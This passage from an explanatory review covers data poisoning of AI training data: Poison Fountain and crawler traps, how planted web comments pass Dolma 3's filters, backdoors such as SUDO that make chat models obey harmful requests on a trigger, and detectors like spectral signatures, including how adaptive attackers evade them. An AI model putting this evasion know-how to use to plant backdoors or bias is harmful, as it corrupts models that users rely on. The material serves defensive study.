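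These results settle part of the argument in atomic128's thread. One participant wrote that anyone could detect Poison Fountain "trivially" with decades-old statistics, such as entropy, word-sequence frequencies and readability scores, and predicted that the methods that once caught Markov-chain spam would catch most of it. That was about right for the crawler traps, which use Markov chains, but Poison Fountain's text comes from a language model, and language models are very good at producing predictable sentences.

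A measure of vocabulary variety was misleading. The two sets of Nepenthes pages scored 135 and 187, against 91 for FineWeb, because a Markov chain rarely repeats a word and so its nonsense seems to have a richer vocabulary than real writing.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

Filters can also catch poison that repeats text they have already processed. Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so developers use MinHash, which compares short summaries of documents to estimate how much their text overlaps.

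The program first cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity J of documents A and B is the number of different runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in the two documents combined:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A hash function then turns every run into a number that looks random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every run in the combined set is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two documents therefore have the same minimum only if they share that run, which happens with probability J. The program repeats this with many hash functions and estimates J as the proportion of matching minimums.

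To avoid comparing all pairs, the program divides the minimums into groups and looks only at documents that match on every number in at least one group. With 14 groups of eight, for example, the chance that it picks out a pair is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

The method matches about 77 per cent of document pairs with a similarity of 0.75 and 5 per cent of those with a similarity of 0.5. It therefore finds copies with small edits but rarely matches pages that only cover the same subject.

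Deduplication is effective against anyone who reuses pages. Zhang and colleagues found a blogger's home-made trap that showed the same small pool of pages under many addresses, and deduplication reduced 179 archived copies to 55 documents. It hardly affects a generator that writes something new each time, such as Poison Fountain, where 98 per cent of the 2,000 responses were unique.

Lists of known errors don't help either. Every defect the readers confirmed appeared exactly once in the 2,000 documents, so searching for it elsewhere would find nothing. The team also tried to spot invented names in code by checking each name against those in half of The Stack. This check wrongly flagged 61.5 per cent of the genuine names in the other half, because a real name can easily be missing from a reference list.

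### Page layout and known attacks

The low survival rates for Nepenthes and Iocaine do not hold for every crawler trap. FineWeb kept 69.1 per cent of archived pages from the blogger's trap and C4 kept 63.6 per cent, although the text on those pages also came from a Markov chain. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the layout helped the pages survive, so they rebuilt it and filled it with their own Markov text. FineWeb kept 91.9 per cent of the rebuilt pages, but only 16.4 per cent when the punctuation alone was changed. Other changes that eliminated nearly all the pages under FineWeb made no difference under C4, which applies different rules.

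Poison Fountain may simply be weak poison, and filters might respond to material that does change a model. To check this, the team tested three published attacks whose effects other researchers had demonstrated. They used 445 film reviews that plant a backdoor in a text classifier, 180 examples from TrojanPuzzle, which targets code-completion models, and 2,000 examples from SUDO, which makes a chat model obey harmful requests when a trigger is present. They ran each poisoned example and its clean original through the filters.

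The survival rates of poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned version sometimes survived more often. Some of SUDO's poisoned examples replace a brief refusal with a long, fluent answer, which rules about length and style tend to favour. The test shows that the filters fail to detect poison even when it has a proven effect. It doesn't show that these attacks would work through web pages, because they target fine-tuning and other specialised training.

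### Checking facts and running code

Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on surface-quality filters to keep such output out of training data. They recommend verifying the libraries that code refers to, the behaviour of programs and the factual claims in text. A reader posted a sample in atomic128's thread that gives some idea of what these checks would involve.

The sample is a short program about how large the Earth looks from a satellite. It gives the Earth's mean radius as 7,381 kilometres, when the true value is about 6,371. For a planet of radius R and a satellite at height h, the correct formula for the angle from the planet's centre to its edge is

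θ = arcsin(R / (R + h))

The program subtracts the satellite's height instead of adding it. This makes the fraction greater than one, and no angle has a sine greater than one, so the program stops with an error. Anyone who ran it once would find this bug. If they corrected only the sign, the program would run normally, but the radius would still be wrong, and it would report an angle of 68.5 degrees instead of 67.0 for a satellite 552 kilometres up. To catch this second error, a checker needs to know either the correct radius or the correct angle.

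Running code finds crashes, but finding wrong results also requires tests with known answers, which most files on the web don't have. Many files are fragments that need other software to run, and a careful developer would run unknown code only on an isolated machine. The amount of computing may be manageable. If each of 100 million files took ten seconds, the job would take about 32 years on one processor, or 12 days on 1,000.

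For text, a developer could have a language model read every page. A billion pages of 1,000 tokens each would total a trillion tokens, about four times the largest corpus in the 250-document study. That would be expensive, but a large company could probably afford it. Accuracy is the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human readers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among the human readers was 0.92, while the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

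The models were better at detecting invented functions and false facts, which they could judge from a single line, than broken logic, which required them to follow the whole document. Three models estimated the overall share of defective documents roughly correctly but flagged the wrong ones. The team did not test the strongest models of 2026, which would probably do better at a higher price per page.

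Filtering by provenance takes fewer resources. The team found archived poison because people had announced the addresses on Reddit, and an AI developer could blocklist those addresses. This would catch the demonstration sites run by the poisoning tools' developers and the participants who publicized their addresses, but it would miss a website that served Poison Fountain's output under its own name without announcing it.

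### How far the poison has travelled

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's January to June 2026 crawls for pages generated at eight publicly disclosed addresses. They found 495 different documents from Nepenthes, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. These came from three addresses, all belonging to the tools' own developers. The researchers found none from the other five, including a site where someone else had installed Poison Fountain.

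Fourteen documents is very few for a project meant to serve a terabyte a day. The count is a lower bound, because the search covered only known addresses and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect. All ten of the archived code files passed the StarCoder2 filters. This is consistent with the main test, but the sample is too small to add much evidence.

The team searched two of the 2025 crawls in FineWeb, a released training corpus, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents, containing the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch". That is roughly the number expected from their filter tests, since Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls and about 3 per cent of such pages survive FineWeb's filters. FineWeb's data ends in June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed.

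Nobody has shown that Poison Fountain or a crawler trap has changed the behaviour of a deployed model. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the output they collected, so their work doesn't show how it would affect even a small one. The 250-document study, which inspired Poison Fountain, doesn't show this either, because it planted a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are different every time, as a participant in atomic128's thread noted. The errors might make a model slightly less accurate overall, but detecting that would require training matching models with and without the poison.

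AI companies have disclosed little about poisoning. Rambler reports that OpenAI is one of the few to acknowledge that its crawlers encounter poisoning attempts, but this doesn't show whether any attempt worked. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals, banks and government may be more exposed than the big chatbots, because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. That is plausible, but Poison Fountain targets crawlers that sweep the open web, and a hospital's own records would not normally include Poison Fountain's pages.

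The clearest public success for AI's saboteurs so far involved search. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the search engine displayed an AI summary stating that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Members of another Reddit community, r/poisonai, had made a running joke of Vance's death from rabies. As with Germain's hot-dog ranking, the joke very probably reached the summary through live search, not training.

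Website operators can't fully control which of these routes their poison takes. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of crawler: those that gather training data, those that fetch pages for a chatbot's current conversation, and those that supply AI search engines. OpenAI runs one of each. A site that sends false pages to all three may mislead someone asking a question that day. Companies say they don't train directly on what their search crawlers collect, but site owners can't verify this.

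## Planted web comments followed through an open data pipeline

Poison Fountain and the crawler traps depend on website owners who agree to serve the poison. But many sites publish text from strangers, most obviously in comment sections, so someone could plant poison on pages they don't own. In July 2026 Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published a method called HalfLife for estimating how much planted text would reach a training corpus. They simulated the planting on saved copies of web pages and ran the modified pages through the open pipeline behind Dolma 3.

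### Earlier work on web-scale datasets

For years, most poisoning research assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an attacker could actually do this, and described two methods.

One, the source of the $60 estimate for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, exploits datasets made of links. If a domain name lapses after the compiler has listed its pictures, a new owner can put different pictures at the same addresses. The team bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and logged who requested the missing files. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of one dataset, and the resulting model misclassified the targeted image 60 per cent of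 the time. They checked two datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

The proposed remedy was to check downloaded files against hashes of the originals, which the maintainers of six datasets began publishing. A mismatch shows that a file has changed but not why. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Most of the rest had probably changed for ordinary reasons such as resizing, and a strict check would discard them all.

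An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, so a false edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in that copy even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, without obstacles such as account bans, an attacker could have corrupted 6.5 per cent of English articles in a snapshot. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

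Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare against and no editors. It also supplies far more text than Wikipedia, which accounts for only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. HalfLife attempts to measure the risk from the rest of the web.

### The HalfLife calculation

Planted text reaches the corpus only if a page accepts it, the crawler and the extraction software capture it, and the page then passes the filters. Graf and colleagues multiply the three probabilities:

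P(included) = P(accepts) × P(captured | accepts) × P(passes filters | captured)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the pages that got through the step before.

The team scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and detected comments on 3.4 per cent of them. They replaced the real comments with short question-and-answer pairs, 37.5 words long on average, and extracted the text with the software used for Dolma 3. The planted words were still present in 71.9 per cent of cases. Of those pages, 28.8 per cent passed the rule-based filters, 40.4 per cent of the remainder passed the English-language checks, and 47.1 per cent of what was left passed the quality classifier. Multiplying these gives a filtering survival rate of about 5.5 per cent, and the whole calculation is

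0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction says 0.15 per cent, which doesn't match its own figures.) For 100,000 pages picked at random from the crawl, it works out like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pages in the crawl | | 100,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted text captured | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
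| English-language checks | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

Very little of this loss is related to poison. Most pages drop out because they have no comments, and the language checks remove pages in other languages regardless of who wrote the comments. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2 per cent of pages passed the filters with their original comments and 5.5 per cent with planted ones, a difference they don't consider significant. Even if the difference is real, the filters are a very weak defence, because they let planted comments through about three-quarters as often as ordinary ones.

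The developers' own figures are consistent with this. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the models trained on Dolma 3, rules and language checks left 38.8 billion of 252.6 billion web pages, or 15 per cent. About 12 per cent of the captured pages with planted comments passed the same two stages, perhaps because pages with comment sections are a bit messier than average.

Deduplication had no effect on the simulated pages, but the simulation may not represent that stage well. The full pipeline combined 104 crawls, many of which had fetched the same pages, and deduplication removed three-quarters of the documents that had passed the earlier filters. A sample from a single crawl contains far fewer repeats. In the full pipeline, ten captures of a page containing an attacker's comment might be reduced to one document in the corpus.

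The 3.4 per cent is the least certain number because the team never posted anything on a live site. They counted pages that display comments, but many of those pages would not publish a comment from a stranger. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23 per cent) let people post without an account. If an attacker could plant text only on pages of that kind, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03 per cent. An attacker could open accounts, but sites may also have moderators and spam protection that cannot be detected from a saved page.

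The 5.5 per cent figure comes from one pipeline, and the Poison Fountain tests showed that survival can vary enormously between pipelines. So 0.13 per cent is a reasonable first estimate for Dolma 3 but little more than a guess for other corpora.

### How many pages 250 documents would take

An attacker needs about n/p attempts to get n documents into the corpus when each attempt succeeds with probability p. To place the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the gibberish experiments, an attacker trying pages at random would need 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300, if the other rates held.

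Both numbers probably make the attack look easier than it is. The poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments averaged about 1,700 tokens each, while a 37-word comment has around 50. So 250 surviving comments would contain about 3 per cent as much poison, and each would be surrounded by other people's text. We can't tell from the earlier experiments whether that would be enough.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. This gives some sense of scale, but it compares a share of raw pages with a share of a finished corpus. It also assumes that an attacker tries every page in the crawl, which would take billions of attempts.

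Documents that pass the filters can also be dropped from the final training mix or repeated in it. The Dolma 3 team dropped lower-quality web pages and repeated some of the best up to seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion contributed to the mix. HalfLife applies a quality cutoff but doesn't model the repetition, so a comment under a highly rated article could have more weight in training than the formula suggests.

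### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Almost 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders, which a visitor's browser fills by running a script. Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. Advertising would otherwise seem an even easier way than commenting to put text on other people's pages, because advertising networks place it automatically and the site owner rarely sees it first.

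Some crawlers run scripts, so the team fetched 10,000 of the pages again with one that did. Most of the slots now filled, but about three-quarters of them held a separate page from the advertising network inside a frame. Browser security rules keep the contents of such a frame out of the surrounding page. Another 5.6 per cent contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, none of it written by an advertiser. The test did not cover sponsored articles or other advertising that publishers place themselves, which would look like normal text to a crawler.

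The same technical accident has limited at least one real propaganda campaign. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked for state-linked propaganda in Common Crawl. It covered Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms whose websites load their articles by script. Common Crawl had archived many of the pages, but the ones the auditors checked contained no article text. The network's press releases, which did not depend on scripts, came through intact.

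DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the opening sentences of known articles to see if it would continue them. It reproduced one of the press releases almost word for word, along with an article from the Russian broadcaster RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered that site out, or the model may have been trained on it without memorising it, and this test can't distinguish the two. Reproducing an article when prompted also doesn't show that the model would present its claims as true. Still, the results come from real pages and a real model, and they support HalfLife's basic premise that getting into the crawl is only one of several hurdles.

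### Rewriting as a defence

Graf and colleagues tested whether the rewriting that some developers apply to web pages also removes poison. They planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the filters, with at least 250 pages for each kind, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Random characters meant to teach a model to produce gibberish survived in 1.2 per cent of the documents, and text meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0 per cent. Both kinds of poison depend on an exact string of characters, which a paraphrase need not preserve. But false or biased claims, such as one brand being better than another, survived in 65.3 per cent, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

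The fourth kind paired a trigger with a harmful answer. The answer survived in 70 per cent of documents and the trigger in only 6.7 per cent. That would probably break the backdoor, since the model couldn't learn to connect the two, but it would leave a lot of harmful text in the corpus.

A rewriter told to remove harmful content may do better than one that only polishes prose. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested this on fine-tuning data with five backdoor attacks and four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the attacks worked 74.6 per cent of the time on average. Plain paraphrasing cut this rate to 41.0 per cent. The paper's own method, which guides the rewriter with similar but harmless examples from a trusted collection, cut it to 30.7 per cent.

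They also prove, under their assumptions, that adding the harmless examples makes a safe rewrite more likely, but not by how much. A backdoor that works 30 per cent of the time is still a serious problem. In one of their tests, on a small fine-tuning set, the method increased the total running time by 38.5 per cent. Rewriting doesn't stop every attack on fine-tuning data either. Draganov and colleagues found poison that still worked after another model had paraphrased every response.

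For pretraining, the main difficulty is that these rewriters don't check facts. A model can recognise a harmful instruction from its wording, but to correct a false claim in a comment it would need accurate information about the subject and permission to change the page's claims.

### What the poison did to trained models

Since biased claims survived best, Graf and colleagues used them to test whether such poison changes a model. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on Dolma 3 web text plus planted passages. In each run, the passages favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, and made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent of the tokens. The team measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted name than to the same statement with the names swapped. A neutral model would score about 50 per cent.

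Clean models scored between 52 and 55 per cent. Every poisoned model scored between 71 and 74 per cent at the highest dose. At the lowest dose, the effect grew with model size, from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to about 11 in the largest.

The team then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety examples, as a developer would before release. Most of the bias disappeared, especially in the larger models. The table gives the percentage-point increase over a clean model of the same size for the 0.1 per cent dose.

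| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Share of effect left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

In the largest model, the remaining effect was between 2 and 3.5 points at all three doses, even though the highest dose was 100 times the lowest. With only 20 test questions for each pair of names, differences that small could easily be due to chance. These results also come from poison formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could spot fairly easily. When the team removed the user and assistant labels so the passages looked more like ordinary comments, the bias after pretraining was about as strong, but fine-tuning eliminated it in the largest model.

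Fine-tuning may not reliably remove this poison. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, the experiment that this one imitates, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters with 0.1 per cent poison, and could still measure the planted preferences and false beliefs after two kinds of post-training. Their poison used several existing chat formats, their pretraining and fine-tuning data were different, and their largest model was bigger than any that Graf and colleagues trained. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagree.

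The doses are also hard to connect to the 0.13 per cent estimate, because the team mixed the poison directly into the training text instead of training on pages that had come through the pipeline. Each run repeated the same 40 passages. The largest model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at the highest dose each passage would have appeared about 26,000 times. Even the lowest dose amounts to about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens.

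The number of comments an attacker would have to post depends on whether the attack requires a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the corpus. If the number matters, getting 10,000 comments to survive would take nearly 8 million attempts on random pages. If the share matters, as it may for claims like these, the lowest dose in Dolma 3's mix of 6 trillion tokens would require about 1.2 million surviving comments, and so close to 900 million attempts. That looks out of reach for most attackers, at least in English. Graf and colleagues warn that languages with less text online may be easier to saturate.

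### Defences aimed at comments

Graf and colleagues propose, but did not test, three changes that developers could make to compensate for filters that score only whole pages.

The most direct defence is comment-aware extraction, in which the software removes comments before the page enters the pipeline or puts them through separate filters. Removal is already in use. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, was built with comment extraction switched off. This shows that removal is practical, but it was not a test of a defence against poison, so it doesn't show how many planted comments removal would miss. On a forum or a question-and-answer site, the users' posts are the content, so a developer who discarded them all would lose a lot of useful text. Separate filters would keep more of it, but they would need a way to tell false claims from true ones.

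Provenance-aware filtering would give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, or flag them for closer checks. Nobody would need to decide whether a particular comment is true. However, the filter would penalise a good article for the comment form underneath it, unless the developer separated the comments from the article. Carlini and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about ranking sites by trustworthiness, and call any such judgement ad hoc. They mention consensus as an alternative, in which a developer accepts an item only if it appears in many places. Mass commenting would defeat a simple version of this by putting the same claim on many sites.

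The third proposal is to compare snapshots of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user text as riskier. Genuine comments are also new at some point, so this would flag a lot of harmless text. It might work better combined with a delay, as in the proposal for Wikipedia. A developer could hold new comments back until a later crawl and drop those that the site's moderators had deleted by then. This would help only where moderators are active and recognise the poison.

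Snapshot comparison would also require changing the pipeline. When Dolma 3's deduplication finds near-identical pages, it keeps only the most recent, so a developer would need to compare the versions before that stage. *RefinedGAW* records the different texts that appeared at the same address over time, which is the kind of history a comparison would need.

Website owners can also make planting harder by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and moderating comments. They already have a reason to do this, since spam annoys readers. In the separate count of pages with comments, 85 per cent used the publishing software WordPress, so stricter default settings in WordPress could protect a large share of the pages at risk.

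## Statistical detection of poisoned examples

Pretraining filters assess a document's text, its layout or sometimes its perplexity, and carefully written poison can pass all these checks. Other detection methods train a model on the suspect data, then look for traces of the poison inside the model. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers with backdoors.

When a neural network processes a picture, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, called a representation. These numbers act as coordinates in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where pictures that the network treats alike lie close together. Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on some pictures of aeroplanes and labels them "bird". The trained network labels both real birds and marked aeroplanes "bird", but it recognises the birds by their feathers and beaks and the aeroplanes by the mark, so their representations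 may differ.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) used this difference to find poison. The method takes the last hidden layer's representations of all examples with one label, reduces their dimensionality, and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres. If some of the examples are poisoned, most of those should end up in one group.

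K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out. The defender therefore needs another test to decide whether the split indicates poison, such as the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared the scores of clean image sets with those of sets that also contained backdoor images. The two ranges overlapped, and many clean sets had some of the highest scores. A clean set can score high because pictures with the same label can fall into two natural groups, such as birds in flight and birds on water.

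### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave every example a score instead of sorting the examples into groups. Their method works on one label at a time:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset and record the representation R(xᵢ) of each example with that label, taken from one of the last layers.
2. Centre the representations by subtracting their average, R̄, from each.
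3. Find the direction v in which the centred points vary most. A standard matrix calculation called singular value decomposition gives this direction as a vector of length one.
4. Score each example by its squared projection, which is the square of its distance from the average as measured along v: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The defender supplies an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that many.

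After removing the suspected examples from every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining data. The method relies on the poisoned examples forming a group some distance from the clean ones. This separation adds variance along the line between the two groups, so the direction of greatest variance points towards the poison.

A two-dimensional example shows how this works and when it fails. Take four clean points at (0, 1), four more at (0, −1) and two poisoned points at (4, 0). The average of all ten is (0.8, 0). After centring, the clean points lie at (−0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), and the poisoned ones at (3.2, 0). The horizontal variance is

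(8 × 0.8² + 2 × 3.2²) / 10 = 2.56

and the vertical variance is only 0.8, so v is horizontal. Each clean point scores 0.8² = 0.64 and each poisoned point scores 3.2² = 10.24. A defender who allowed for two poisoned examples would remove the three highest scorers, which are both poisoned points and one clean one.

Now move the two poisoned points to (0.5, 0), much closer to the clean data:

| | Poison at (4, 0) | Poison at (0.5, 0) |
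|---|---:|---:|
| Average of all points | (0.8, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Horizontal variance | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| Vertical variance | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score of each clean point | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Score of each poisoned point | 10.24 | 0.00 |
| Clean points removed | 1 | 3 |
| Poisoned points removed | 2 | 0 |

The natural spread of the clean data is now the largest source of variance, so v is vertical. The poisoned points don't vary in that direction, so they get the lowest possible score. The method removes three clean points and keeps all the poison.

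The amount of poison also matters. If a share ε of the points is poisoned and lies at (d, 0), the horizontal variance is ε(1 − ε)d² and the vertical variance is 1 − ε. The horizontal variance is larger only if

d² > 1/ε

With 20 per cent poison, as in the example, d has to exceed about 2.24, and with 1 per cent it has to exceed 10. At 0.00016 per cent, the poison's share of the largest corpus in the 250-document study, d would have to exceed about 790. Tran and colleagues prove a more general result of the same form. If the variance within each group is at most σ² in every direction, their method can reliably separate the groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. They note that the 6 is fairly arbitrary, but the distance required by their result still grows as the poison becomes rarer.

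Labels make poisoned examples easier to detect in training data for image classifiers. In the team's experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, 250 poisoned pictures made up about 0.5 per cent of the dataset but 5 per cent of the pictures with the label the attacker had chosen. Web text for pretraining has no such labels, so the defender would need another way to divide it into groups where the poison is more common.

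The method worked very well on CIFAR-10. The triggers were small shapes or single pixels, and before filtering, the poisoned networks gave the attacker's label to between 74 and 99.9 per cent of test pictures with triggers. Filtering removed every poisoned picture in nine of the 16 main runs. The worst run left 57 of 250, which was evidently too few to keep the backdoor working. After retraining, the networks in all 16 runs gave the attacker's label to triggered pictures at a rate within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data.

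The team also tested whether a more varied class would hide the poison by merging cats and dogs into a single "pets" label. The method still removed all or nearly all of it. But it failed when they applied it directly to the pixels, because pictures vary too much for a small mark to stand out. Training a network amplifies the mark because the mark reliably predicts the label. The defender therefore has to train on the poisoned data, filter it, and then train again. The extra training takes little compute for a small image classifier, but it could nearly double the compute needed for a large pretraining run unless the defender could find the same poison with a much smaller model.

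### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker trying to evade spectral signatures will want poison that resembles the second case in the table. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poison whose representations lay close to those of clean pictures. The researchers made detection easier by specifying which category was poisoned and letting the defence flag 135 pictures when only 100 were poisoned. The defence found none of the poison for most of the category pairs they tried, and about half in the best case.

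The method is still useful because it catches attackers who reuse an old attack without checking it against known defences, and because hiding poison from a detector may weaken the poison's effect. But a high detection rate against attacks that predate a defence is weak evidence of how the defence will perform once attackers have read about it.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more fundamental objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. Detectors such as spectral signatures treat poison as outliers, an idea borrowed from robust statistics, which studies how to draw conclusions from partly corrupted data. Classical results in that field depend on knowing something about the clean data, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a trigger is indistinguishable from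 any other feature of the data.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they appeared with a hat. A dataset could plausibly include some cats in hats, so it's unclear why a detector should flag those pictures. In the second, they left the training data unchanged. The model had learned from ordinary photographs to associate tennis balls with the "tennis ball" label so strongly that adding a ball to a picture of something else could change its answer. Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

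The same dataset could therefore come from an attacker or from ordinary photographers. A detector that sees only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so in one of them it will be wrong. Every defence has to assume something about the poison or the clean data, and it fails when the assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume:

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | When it fails |
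|---|---|---|
| Poison lies apart from clean data in the model's representations | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | An adaptive attacker brings the two closer together |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Methods that search for such triggers | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poison does not improve accuracy on clean inputs | Inverse self-paced learning | The poison carries correct labels and teaches something useful |
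| Many clean examples support each useful feature | Voting by separately trained models | The task depends on rare examples |

Their own proposal assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be a model's average score on examples with a certain feature when k of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

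Pictures of a rare dog breed have high strength because each new one noticeably improves recognition of the breed, while pictures of grass have low strength. A successful backdoor must be strong at some point as poisoned examples are added, because a model trained without them doesn't respond to the trigger and a model trained with enough of them does. If some natural feature is stronger than the backdoor, an attacker could use that feature as a more effective trigger, and the team sees no reason for a detector to single out the weaker one.

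To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks for each experiment, mostly on random halves of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training picture affected the networks' answers on every other picture. They then searched for groups of pictures that strongly reinforced one another and removed the highest-scoring 10 per cent, or 20 per cent in one heavily poisoned experiment. The table gives accuracy on pictures with the trigger in four of their eight experiments, so a low figure means the backdoor still works. Clean accuracy without a defence was about 87 per cent.

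| Poison | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| False labels, 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Correct labels, 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Correct labels, 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |

Spectral signatures did badly against poison with false labels in tests by Khaddaj and colleagues, although Tran and colleagues had reported near-complete success against the same general type. The two teams used different networks, attack settings and versions of the algorithm, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that a detector's success depends a lot on the details of the attack.

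The new method worked in all eight experiments but reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. It also requires training 100,000 networks, which is infeasible for a large model. Inverse self-paced learning did about as well in most of the experiments, but in one it restored accuracy to only 71 per cent.

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument is strong, but it applies only to detectors that rely on the data alone. Provenance can distinguish two identical pictures if one came from a trusted photographer and the other from an unknown account. A developer may also want to find natural triggers. If a tennis ball can override everything else in a picture, the classifier has a weakness that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone planted it. But deleting every example with a strong feature would also remove useful rare examples.

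### Voting by models trained on separate slices

A developer can also leave the poison in the data and limit how much any one example can affect the model's answers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into slices, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every answer. A hash function assigns each example to a slice based only on its content. Adding or deleting an example therefore changes one slice, one model and at most one vote.

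Suppose 170 models vote "dog" and 60 vote "cat". The best a poisoned example can do for the attacker is to turn one dog vote into a cat vote, which narrows the gap of 110 by two. After 54 such examples the vote is 116 to 114, and "dog" still wins. After 55 it is tied at 115. After 56, "cat" wins by 116 to 114. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer cannot change as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

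⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. A vote of 170 to 60 gives 55 or 54, depending on the tie-break. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so the same vote is safe against about 27 alterations.

Researchers call this a certified defence because the limit is mathematically guaranteed. The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, even if the attacker knows the whole method and writes the most damaging examples possible. However, it applies separately to each answer, and when the vote is close it covers very few poisoned examples.

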